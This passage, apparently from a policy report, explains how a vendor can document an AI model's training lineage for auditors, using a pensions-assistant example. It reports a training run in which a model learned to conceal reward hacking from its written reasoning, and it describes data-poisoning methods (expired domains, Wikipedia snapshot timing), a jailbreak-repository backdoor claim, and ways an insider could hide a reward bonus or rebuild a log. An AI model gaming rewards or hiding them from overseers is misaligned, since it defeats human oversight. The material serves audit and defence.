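The fine-tuning set is much smaller, so the vendor can document each example in detail. For a sample conversation about a widow's claim, the vendor would record who or what wrote the question and the answer, who edited them, which version of the writing instructions applied, and who reviewed the result. If a model wrote the answer, the record must also include that model's version and the prompt. A vendor that sells several sizes of the assistant may need a separate record for each. The OLMo 2 release, for example, lists fine-tuning data by model size.

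A preference label is a person's judgement about which of two answers is better. Its record contains both answers, the checkpoint that produced them, the choice, the time and a code for the rater. The vendor keeps the rater's name elsewhere, but the code lets an investigator find every label from a rater who turns out to have taken bribes. The instructions to raters belong in the record too, because honest raters who follow slanted instructions produce slanted labels.

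The vendor then uses the labels to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much it predicts the raters would like it. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its predictions fit the labels, but nobody can read a single rater's influence from those weights. If the record includes the labels, an investigator can remove one rater's choices, retrain the reward model and see which scores change.

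### Reinforcement learning

Most of the data in reinforcement learning is generated during the run. The pensions assistant might receive a claimant's file, look up contributions in a simulated copy of the agency's case system, and draft a letter explaining the award. An automatic grader checks the figures, the reward model scores the explanation, and the trainer adjusts the weights. The vendor can hash the task file in advance, but that file contains only a small part of what the model learns from.

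In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and the trainer compares the scores. An attempt with score *r* gets the value (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the group's average score and *s* is its standard deviation. For example, if the task is to write a letter and four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The good letters get +1 and become more likely, while the bad ones get −1 and become less likely. If a faulty grader gave all four a score of 1, none would differ from the average, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. A vendor that keeps only the successful attempts therefore can't reconstruct what the training did.

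Seeds can't replace the stored attempts either. Each attempt depends on the model's exact weights at that moment, and the weights keep changing during training. Large computer clusters also produce tiny numerical differences between runs, which can change one word and then everything after it. The vendor needs to save each attempt with its scores, the version of the model that produced it and any replies from the simulated case system.

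The record should include the environment's code, because the assistant would learn to miscalculate pensions from a rounding error in the simulated case system. It should also include the exact version of each grader. A hash of the file is enough for a test script. A reward model needs its own lineage traced back to the raters' labels, and a general-purpose model acting as a judge needs a record of the instructions it received.

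The reward settings determine how the trainer combines the scores, for example how much weight accuracy gets relative to tone and how large the penalty is for a long letter. They are also a good place to hide an insertion. An insider could add a small bonus for letters that steer claimants towards one private pension firm, which would take one line in a settings file and leave every document and task clean.

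Reward settings can also go wrong by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The model began to mention hacking less, while signs of hacking in its solutions became more common.

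The figures come from Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without that visibility into the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the drop.

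A record that listed only the penalty's name and size could have looked the same for both runs, so the vendor also has to record whether each reward or penalty applies to the final answer, the reasoning or both. The training program should export the settings it actually used, because a document written beforehand would describe what the engineers intended. Google made its measurements on an existing run, which is possible only when a company keeps enough of a run's output to analyse later.

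The last step is release. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise it and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They also want the log to record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave. The record of intended behaviour is useful against secret loyalties. If the pensions assistant turns out to favour a firm, the agency can check whether the vendor disclosed that behaviour as intended.

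### Linking and signing the entries

An auditor's software can follow the charity's guide from crawl to release only if every step's record uses the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has a general format called PROV. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains that PROV describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a dataset or a checkpoint, an activity is something that happens to it, and an agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for it.

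Standard relations connect the entries in the record. The filter run *used* the raw pages and the filter model. The filtered corpus *wasGeneratedBy* the filter run and *wasAttributedTo* the data lead. Deduplication then *used* the filtered corpus, and so on to the released model. A program can follow these links backwards to list every dataset and training run that contributed to the released model, if the vendor recorded each one.

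Software can produce much of this automatically. In *yProv4ML*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) present a tool that captures training records in a PROV format and needs few changes to the training code. They criticise existing tools such as MLflow, a common program for logging experiments, for their proprietary formats and limited support for lineage. Another tool, MLflow2PROV, extracts lineage from what these programs already log, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

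It is less certain how well such tools would work across a whole pipeline. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools and methods for monitoring, auditing and documenting machine-learning systems. It finds that most of them cover isolated parts of the process and rarely connect them, and that few studies test them in realistic production settings. A vendor could probably assemble the pensions assistant's record with existing tools, but would have to do much of the work of connecting them itself.

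A PROV record describes what happened, but anyone can write a false one. An attestation adds a signature. In in-toto, a framework from software security, an attestation identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it in a part called the predicate. For example, the vendor's filtering system could sign a claim that version 7.4 of the filters produced a particular file from particular inputs. The signature identifies who made the claim, and the hash prevents anyone from attaching the claim to a different file, but neither proves that the claim is true.

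Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, apply this method to language models. They define six training claims:

- the datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment
- the main training settings, with hashed seeds
- the type of hardware and its software, also hashed
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the hashes of the outputs

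The claim contains only hashes of the seeds, so it doesn't reveal them, but an auditor can use the hashes to check any seed the vendor discloses later. For the pensions assistant, these claims would cover much of pretraining but little that is specific to reinforcement learning. Reward settings could go under configuration, but no claim explicitly covers the graders, environments or model attempts, and none requires an approver's name.

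The developer puts six release claims in an AI bill of materials so that a customer knows how to handle the finished model. The claims cover the model's identity, file format, any embedded code, security scan results, a test summary, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. Before a model enters a customer's system, a program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate checks the claims and signatures and scans the files. It then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

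In the one worked case, a team downloads another developer's model from a public site. The model has no signing identity, and its file format allows code to run when the file opens. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the team then opens the model in an isolated environment and it makes unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it.

This walkthrough is theoretical, and the four-page position paper reports no test results. Tan and colleagues plan later experiments with compromised software packages, malicious files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate could score well by quarantining a backdoored model because its paperwork was incomplete. A backdoor in the pensions vendor's own model would be a harder test,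 because that model would arrive with complete paperwork. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need separate testing.

### Gaps inherited from other models

In the example so far, the vendor trained its model from scratch. Many vendors would instead start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, and fine-tune it on pension cases. The first five rows of the vendor's table would then shrink to one, listing the model's name, the download address, the date and a hash of the file. Even if the vendor documented its own fine-tuning perfectly, it could still know almost nothing about the trillions of tokens the developer used to train the original model.

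A vendor often can't fill this gap because the original developer never released the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, provides what it calls the model flow: every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into the model. It distinguishes fully open models such as Marin, Apertus and Olmo from open-weight ones, whose developers release only the final checkpoints. A vendor that starts from a fully open model can attach that model's published history to its own records. An agency that insisted on fully open models would have fewer to choose from, and *Olmo 3* says only that its 32-billion-parameter base model surpasses the other fully open ones.

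A vendor's record has a similar gap when the vendor trains on another model's answers. Suppose the vendor pays for access to a rival's model and uses it to write 100,000 sample letters. The vendor can store every prompt and letter, along with the date and the model's advertised name. But it can't hash the model's weights without access to them, and the rival might update the model without changing its name. The vendor also doesn't know what data the rival trained on, which matters because a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless.

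The vendor may have built its quality filter or reward model on an open-weight model, or used one to judge attempts during reinforcement learning. These ancestors are easy to overlook. They don't write the letters to claimants, but they influence which behaviour the assistant learns. The vendor should list them with the other ancestors and state where the record of each one's history ends.

A vendor might use an AI model to reconstruct missing history from surviving documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* notes that this may recover part of the lineage but warns of hallucination and confirmation bias. The vendor should label reconstructed entries as guesses, or an auditor may mistake them for records made during training.

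Because of these gaps, an agency that adopted a gate like Tan and colleagues' and quarantined every model with an undocumented ancestor would block most products built on open-weight models. For low-risk work, the agency could instead accept the ancestor's file hash and extra tests. It could still require a documented history for assistants that decide claims or handle secrets.

### The cost of storage

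Saving the pensions assistant's weights after each of 100,000 pretraining steps would take 200 petabytes (PB) of storage, at two terabytes (TB) a snapshot. In a 60-day run, each step would last about 52 seconds, so the cluster would have to write almost 40 gigabytes (GB) every second.

Storing everything on Banerjee and Aarne's fuller list for each step would take much more space. The list includes the gradients (the calculated directions for changing the weights) and the state of the optimiser (the program that makes the changes). With a common optimiser, these bring the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB per step. The list also includes the weights before and after each update, but the vendor can skip one of these because each step starts with the weights the previous step produced.

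Records of the data are far smaller. An eight-byte identifier for each of 10 billion documents takes 80 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The batch list needs an entry for each time the model reads a document, so five passes over all of them would take 400 GB.

The table below uses an assumed storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud storage ordinarily costs. The sizes of web pages, attempts and environments are also rough assumptions.

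| Record | Calculation | Size | Monthly cost, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document identifiers in batch order, one pass | 10 billion × 8 bytes | 80 GB | $1.60 |
| Hash of each document | 10 billion × 32 bytes | 320 GB | $6.40 |
| Web address of each document | 10 billion × 100 bytes | 1 TB | $20 |
| Identifier and reason for each discarded page | 90 billion × 9 bytes | 810 GB | $16 |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts | 100 million × 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 8 TB | $160 |
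| Full training text | 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 60 TB | $1,200 |
| Simulated environments | 100,000 × 1 GB | 100 TB | $2,000 |
| Weights at 1,000 checkpoints | 1,000 × 2 TB | 2 PB | $40,000 |
| Raw web pages, compressed | 100 billion × 40 kilobytes | 4 PB | $80,000 |
| Weights at every step | 100,000 × 2 TB | 200 PB | $4 million |
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state at every step | 100,000 × 16 TB | 1,600 PB | $32 million |

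The OLMo 2 developers released thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Their largest model has 32 billion weights, so each of its checkpoints fills only 64 GB at two bytes per weight, and 3,000 of them would take up less space than 100 snapshots of the pensions model. The release shows that a developer can keep a detailed history, but the history of a much larger model needs to be more selective.

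A reasonable compromise is to save the weights every 100 steps and keep the batch list and settings for the steps in between. An auditor who suspected a problem in one stretch of training could then rerun it and compare the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences. To resume training properly, the auditor would also need the optimiser's state, which brings a checkpoint to about 14 TB. The vendor could save that state at every tenth checkpoint, which would add 1.2 PB of storage at a cost of about $24,000 a month.

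Excluding the optimiser's state and the two every-step records, everything in the table comes to about 6.2 PB, or $123,000 a month for one copy. Keeping copies in other places would multiply that cost, and engineers' time would add to it. A company that can train a trillion-weight model can afford this, and it could save money by keeping the extracted text without the raw pages. The expensive snapshots at every step are the only records here that an agency should expect to do without. Batch lists, preference labels, reward settings and model attempts together cost less to store each month than an hour of a lawyer's time, so storage cost is not a good reason for a vendor to refuse to keep them.

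## Whether the origin of web-scale text can be documented

The pensions vendor could cheaply store a web address for each of its 10 billion documents, but the "origin" of a web page can also mean the time of capture, the exact bytes the server sent, the author, or the author's motive. A vendor can document the address, time and bytes for an entire crawl, but it can rarely identify the author, and no crawler can record the author's motive.

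### What a crawler can record

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has downloaded web pages since 2008 and publishes them as a free archive. For each page its crawler fetches, the archive stores the server's reply with the address, the time and a hash of the page. Anyone can later look up what the server sent, although Common Crawl cuts off very large files.

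A web archive records when the crawler visited a page, which may have been online for minutes or years by then. A server can also send crawlers a different version from the one it sends human visitors, in which case the archive holds an exact copy of a page that no reader saw. Before training, the vendor removes menus and formatting from the page. To connect the training text with the archive, the vendor needs one hash for the raw page and another for the extracted text.

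A guide on a charity's website may have a byline, but a crawler cannot check it. The charity might have hired a freelancer or copied the text from another charity, or someone else might have recently bought its domain. On a forum, one URL can lead to posts from dozens of accounts, and an account name doesn't identify a person.

If a pension firm paid the charity to add a sentence to its guide recommending the firm's product, the archive would still record the correct address, time and bytes, but not the payment. A buyer worried about poisoning cares most about this kind of fact, but has to get it from elsewhere, for example from a journalist who discovers the deal. The buyer can then use the recorded addresses to check whether the guide was in the training data.

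### Pages that change after someone lists them

A web address is a poor guide to content that can change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Earlier research on poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could get data into a training set, and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider could get it in.

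The first attack uses the lapsed domains mentioned earlier and works on datasets that link to content instead of storing it. Many image datasets contain only links and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 to gain control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images.

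COYO-700M was already vulnerable to poisoning when it was released. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and by then anyone could buy the expired domains that hosted 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such small shares matter by replacing 1,000 images, or one in 400,000, in a private copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify their chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

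The researchers bought some of the expired domains themselves, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

The second weakness affects sites that publish periodic snapshots. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live encyclopedia and offers regular copies instead. Volunteers quickly undo most vandalism, but a bad edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have predicted the timing well enough to put edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. They did not account for bans or limits on how fast an account can edit, so a real attacker would have managed less. Most of the other languages they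 studied were more exposed than English, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

A hash fixes the first weakness. The person who compiles the list computes a hash of each image, and users discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues built a checking option into the most popular download tool. However, harmless changes such as resizing an image also alter its hash. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018 were still online. Only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would have lost two thirds of the dataset.

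A hash does not protect against the second weakness, because the bad edit is already in the snapshot when anyone computes the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. The delay would not help with edits that look correct to a human reviewer.

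Neither remedy works well for Common Crawl, because the open web has no original version to compare with, as a list of pictures does, and no editors, as Wikipedia does. Web pages also change so often that a large change is not suspicious.

Practice has improved since 2023, at least for text. FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens that the model-sharing company Hugging Face published in 2024, contains both the text and its web addresses. Everyone who downloads a given version gets the same text, so buying a lapsed domain afterwards does not change the dataset. An attacker has to alter the page before the crawl, and the page has to pass the filters. But three datasets in Carlini and colleagues' survey came out after the first version of their paper and still had no hashes. A vendor that runs its own crawler also collects fresh pages each time, including anything that new owners have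 posted on lapsed domains.

### How well people document datasets now

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, has spent several years tracing datasets to their sources by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. The hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time. Hugging Face listed 66 per cent of the licences checked under the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the dataset's author intended.

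Much of the missing information existed, but people had lost it while copying and repackaging the data. By searching papers, code repositories and websites, the auditors reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from 72 to 30 per cent, but even as experts they could not find a licence for the rest.

A larger audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered 3,916 datasets from 798 original sources. For more than 55 per cent of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with restrictions at the source. For 15 per cent of the synthetic datasets, the generator was recorded as "ChatGPT, version unspecified". A vendor that used one of these datasets could not tell a buyer exactly which model had written the data, which the buyer needs to know to judge the risk of subliminal learning.

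These audits measured licences more than authorship, and their text datasets were for post-training, so the error rates don't apply to web crawls. The rates are still discouraging, because such datasets usually have a named creator and often a paper describing them, while a typical web page has neither.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to connect 152,246 models on Hugging Face to identifiable training datasets. They succeeded for only 39,942, about a quarter, even when they counted datasets declared by a model's ancestors. They could not identify the dataset behind nearly a fifth of the dataset names that developers gave.

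Pretraining data is poorly documented. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 points of disclosure about pretraining. The average was 8.9, and no release met all 24. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the standard for reporting the amount of data, but only one met the standard for disclosing public datasets. Islam and Zaman note that naming Common Crawl as a source does not show which pages the developer selected or how it processed them.

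Newer models often came with less information than older ones. Islam and Zaman's documentation score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave their proportions, while later Llama reports offered only broad descriptions or categories. An agency that accepts a vendor's documentation for one model should require new documentation for every upgrade. The scores cover only public documents. Developers may keep better private records, but outsiders cannot check them.

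### When a correct address misleads

The charity's guide appeared on 40 other sites. An investigator could sort the copies by capture time, but the earliest capture might not be the original, because the crawler may have reached a copy first or never visited the charity's site. The first version of a much-copied text, such as a press release or an old joke, may be impossible to find.

Copies may also replace originals more often in future. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), another audit from the Data Provenance Initiative, followed 14,000 web domains that supplied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large collections of web text. Within a year, website restrictions had fully closed off at least 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent in its most important and actively maintained sources. If a newspaper blocks crawlers and the sites that copy its articles do not, a crawler that obeys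 the rules will collect only the copies. Its records would correctly show where the text was collected, but would list the copying sites as publishers instead of the newspaper.

Machine-written pages are a second problem. A crawler stores them like any other page, and few are labeled. Software for detecting machine-written text makes mistakes, especially after a person has edited the text. The capture date helps somewhat, since a page archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is unlikely to be a chatbot's work. For later pages, the vendor usually can't tell whether a model wrote the text, let alone which one. It therefore cannot rule out that some of the text came from an earlier version of the model it is training.

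*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. For one part of the corpus, its developers included only datasets whose text was not model-generated, which they identified using the Data Provenance Initiative's hand-made labels. Hand labelling is feasible for a few thousand datasets with known creators, but nobody has labelled billions of web pages this way.

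Coordinated propaganda is a harder case because the record can be complete and accurate. The Pravda network, for example, republishes pro-Kremlin material on websites in dozens of languages. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their operators are targeting crawlers and chatbots. A vendor that collected these pages could record every address, time and hash correctly.

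Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has worked. Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but many chatbots search the web while answering, so the claims may come from those searches rather than from training data. A training record would help to separate the two explanations, because the vendor could count the documents from the network's domains that entered each training run. The count would miss sites that nobody has yet linked to the network and respectable sites that repeated its stories.

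The best-known report of planted text reaching a commercial model, the case of Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek R1, rests on the model's behaviour. This makes it weaker evidence than Banerjee and Aarne suggest when they describe it as a successful backdoor. Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), the first-hand account, reports that a request referring to this work led R1 to drop its restrictions without access to the internet. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned from the repository.

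The account includes no training record or confirmation from DeepSeek. Pliny's prompts also circulated on social media, so R1 could have learned them from copies, and a model with weak safety training might have complied with the request even without having seen them. The account is also unclear about whether the text entered during pretraining or fine-tuning. R1 had quite likely seen Pliny's work somewhere, but the evidence doesn't establish that this repository caused the behaviour.

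DeepSeek could have settled the matter by searching a list of its training documents for the repository's address and text. Public code is easier to trace than most web text because the archive Software Heritage preserves repositories and gives their contents permanent identifiers. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) proposes a tool that matches a model's code to its training data, and notes that existing infrastructure supplies author and licence information for openly released training sets. Like every method of tracing code after the fact, the tool fails when the developer keeps its data secret, and DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data.

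The repository's address would also have been a useful warning in advance. Pliny did not hide what the repository contained, so a reviewer who saw the address on a list of sources would have had good reason to exclude it. An attacker who wanted to avoid exclusion would choose an unremarkable name.

### What fully published corpora show

The corpora that developers have published in full are the best evidence that lineage can be documented at web scale. One version of Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its OLMo models, had 4.367 billion documents, according to a copy of its description on Hugging Face. About 3.37 billion of them came from Common Crawl. According to documentation from Oumi, which makes software for training models, each entry has an identifier and its text, with optional fields for the source and two dates.

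Its successor, Dolma 3, has much more detailed entries. In a sample on Hugging Face, the fields for a web page include its address, capture date, the crawl it came from, a hash of the text, quality scores and the number of exact duplicates, but not its author.

Ai2 published both the text it considered for training and the text it used. *Olmo 3* describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a mix of about 6 trillion for pretraining. The description of Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* opens with a warning that anyone interested in the training data should look at the mix instead. A vendor that gave an agency only the pool would be listing trillions of tokens that may not have been used to train the model.

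Records like these let an outsider count the pages from a particular site, check whether a page predates some event, or compare its text with Common Crawl's copy. The OLMoTrace tool can search the training text for passages that match a model's answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such records turn a developer's narrative about its model into a chain of events that others can verify.

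A sceptic would reply that this record of origin is mostly a long list of web addresses. Common Crawl supplies 76 per cent of the Dolma 3 mix, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on a different set of models trained on the same data. Unidentified people wrote most of those pages for unknown reasons. The original Dolma contains 3,370 million Common Crawl documents, and a person who spent just one second on each, too little time to judge it, would need about 107 years.

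The published files may also differ slightly from what the model received. The SwaFlow developers found that the web portion of Dolma 3 marks repeated passages for removal but includes no instructions for removing them. These passages occur in 14.3 per cent of the documents and make up 1.63 per cent of the text. The developers left them in, so their corpus differs from the one behind Ai2's models. The discrepancy is small for most purposes, but it affects far more than the 250 documents that can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

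Some developers try to avoid the problem by using less of the web. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on a small, openly licensed corpus, which was chosen for better provenance at the expense of scale. The corpus has 20.1 billion tokens, about one 750th of the pensions vendor's 15 trillion. Even so, 73 per cent of it is general web text, taken from a larger collection that somebody else had assembled. An open licence also doesn't reveal why a page was published, since an attacker can put one on a poisoned page.

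The list can't show which pages are trustworthy, as the sceptic says, but it lets a buyer act whenever investigators, journalists or other governments discover that a site is untrustworthy, often years after a crawl. Without the list, the buyer has to ask the vendor and rely on the answer. An address, a date and the stored text are usually enough for this purpose.

### How much detail a buyer needs

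How quickly a buyer can act depends on how detailed the vendor's record is. A list of the largest web domains, like the one in the EU's public summary, gives little detail, and a list of source types is hardly better. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes several corpora documented by source type, including WanJuan, which has more than 500 million documents drawn from web pages, encyclopedias, books, patents, textbooks and exam questions. A buyer could not use this description to check whether the corpus includes a particular suspicious site.

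A more useful record lists every dataset and how heavily the developer used it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises such a record for Soofi S, a German and English model. It gives each source's number of tokens, number of repetitions and contribution to each of three training phases. For commercially licensed text, the developers release totals without the documents. Much of the corpus consists of datasets that NVIDIA published, so a buyer looking for a particular web page would have to search NVIDIA's files.

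A per-document manifest lists every document with its address, capture time and hash. The most complete version also includes the text and the order in which the model received it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They published the whole pretraining dataset and designed the training program so that the starting seed and the manifests determine the order of the documents, regardless of how many machines are used. An auditor can therefore reconstruct exactly which text the model received at any step. The pensions vendor's model is about 600 times larger, and no one has yet published a comparable record at that scale.

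The table assumes that a foreign intelligence service has been running 150 small websites and that an ally has just sent the agency the sites' addresses.

| Record the buyer holds | What the buyer can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Largest domains | Check whether any of the 150 is among the biggest sources, which is unlikely | Whether the vendor used the sites at all |
| Named datasets | Search the public datasets on the list | What the vendor's filters kept, and anything in its private crawls |
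| Datasets with token counts | Estimate the most that the sites could have contributed through each public dataset | Which pages survived filtering |
| Per-document manifest | Count the pages from the 150 sites and look for archived copies | The wording, if no archive has a copy; copies on other sites |
| Manifest, text and training order | Read every page, find copies elsewhere and identify the training steps that used them | Other sites run by the same service that nobody has identified |

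For the pensions contract, the agency should ask for a per-document manifest with the stored text. Storage would cost little. The main difficulty would be keeping the entries attached to the text through filtering and deduplication, which Ai2 has largely managed for billions of documents.

The agency should not ask the vendor to certify who wrote each web page, because the certificate would be guesswork. It can reasonably ask for the names of people the vendor deals with directly, such as data suppliers, contractors who write fine-tuning examples and raters who compare answers. The vendor can pay these people, check their identities and stop working with them, and their data is a small enough share of the total for someone to review.

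A vendor may refuse to hand over a manifest that reveals its choice of data. The agency could then send its list of 150 sites to the vendor and ask how many pages from those sites the model was trained on. But the agency would have to trust that the vendor searched the original manifest and had not deleted embarrassing entries.

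## How a tamper-evident log works and what it proves

A tamper-evident log lets the agency check whether anyone has edited or deleted entries in the manifest that the vendor searches for the 150 sites. As the vendor builds the manifest, it gives the agency a short fingerprint of everything logged so far. If anyone later changes or deletes one of those entries, the manifest no longer matches the fingerprint. The technique is decades old, and web browsers rely on it.

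### One hash, then a chain of them

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash, so an agency that kept the hash of the charity's pension guide could later check whether the vendor had handed over the original.

The agency would have to store 320 GB of hashes to keep one for each of 10 billion documents. With a hash chain, it keeps only the last hash. The vendor hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on. In symbols, *C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ), where *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ is the hash after adding it, and ‖ means joining two strings. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so changing the fifth entry alters the fifth hash and every later one, including the last.

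Checking one entry in a chain takes a lot of data. To prove that the guide is the fifth entry, the vendor has to supply data for every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that a chain of 80 million events might need 800 MB to prove that it contains one randomly chosen event. Their alternative, based on a tree of hashes, needed 3 KB.

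### A tree of four documents

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit hashes of 17, 42, 63 and 81 for documents A, B, C and D. The rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits.

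| Pair | Calculation | Combined hash |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| C and D | 3 × 63 + 7 × 81 = 756 | 56 |
| AB and CD | 3 × 45 + 7 × 56 = 527 | 27 (the root) |

The agency writes down 27. A year later it asks the vendor to prove that document C was in the log. The vendor sends C, the hash of D, which is 81, and the combined hash of A and B, which is 45. The agency hashes C itself and gets 63, combines that with 81 to get 56, and combines 45 with 56 to get 27. This is an inclusion proof, which the agency has checked without seeing A, B or D. If the vendor had altered C so that its hash became 64, the same steps would have given 59 and then 48 instead of 27.

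The agency also needs to know that the vendor has only added to the log. Suppose the agency saved the root when the log held only A, B and C. C had no partner yet, so the vendor combined its hash, 63, directly with 45, the hash for A and B. That gives 3 × 45 + 7 × 63 = 576, so the root was 76. After D arrives, the vendor sends the agency a consistency proof, which consists of 45, 63 and D's hash, 81. The agency uses 45 and 63 to recompute the old root, 76, and all three to recompute the new one, 27. The same hashes for A, B and C went into both roots, so the vendor has not changed those documents.

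The toy rule has only 100 possible results, so a cheat could easily find numbers that fit. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷, too many for this to be practical. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, also requires the log's software to put one byte in front of a document before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a document.

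### Ten billion documents

Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. The number of documents, ten billion, is between 2³³ and 2³⁴, so at most 34 steps separate a document from the root. An inclusion proof needs about 34 hashes of 32 bytes, or roughly 1 KB. A consistency proof needs at most 35 hashes. Storing the combined hashes as well would roughly double the vendor's 320 GB, but the vendor can recompute them instead.

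Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. At the higher rate, a single core from 2009 would log 10 billion documents in 11 days. The pensions vendor has many newer cores, and it can sign one root for a large batch instead of signing after every document. It can also log its filter runs, reward settings and model attempts, because any file with a hash can be an entry.

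Even so, an inclusion proof can't show that the vendor has disclosed every page it used from the 150 sites. If the vendor trained on 60 pages from those sites, it could send the agency 40 of them with valid proofs and omit the rest. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build such systems, warns that an ordinary log can't prove that a search found every match. Anyone who needs certainty has to download and read every entry.

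Crosby and Wallach get around this by having each point in the tree carry a summary of the entries below it, which the hashes also cover. For the pensions log, the summary could be a compressed list of web domains that sometimes includes a domain by mistake but never leaves one out. The vendor would open every branch whose summary matched one of the 150 sites, and the agency would check that the summaries of the closed branches matched none of them. The vendor has to choose what to summarise when it creates the log, so the agency would need to require search by domain in the contract.

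### Who holds the root

The vendor signs each root along with the date and the number of entries, so it can't later deny having issued that root. A signed root is small even for a large log. In the *tlog cosignature* specification's example, the name, size and root of an imaginary log with 20,852,163 entries take up three short lines.

Roots held only by the vendor do not protect the agency. An executive could have someone delete a document, rebuild the tree and sign a new root with an old date. Every proof generated from the rebuilt tree would then verify against the new root. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the log's operator may be dishonest and that outsiders collect the roots and demand proofs. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries behind it.

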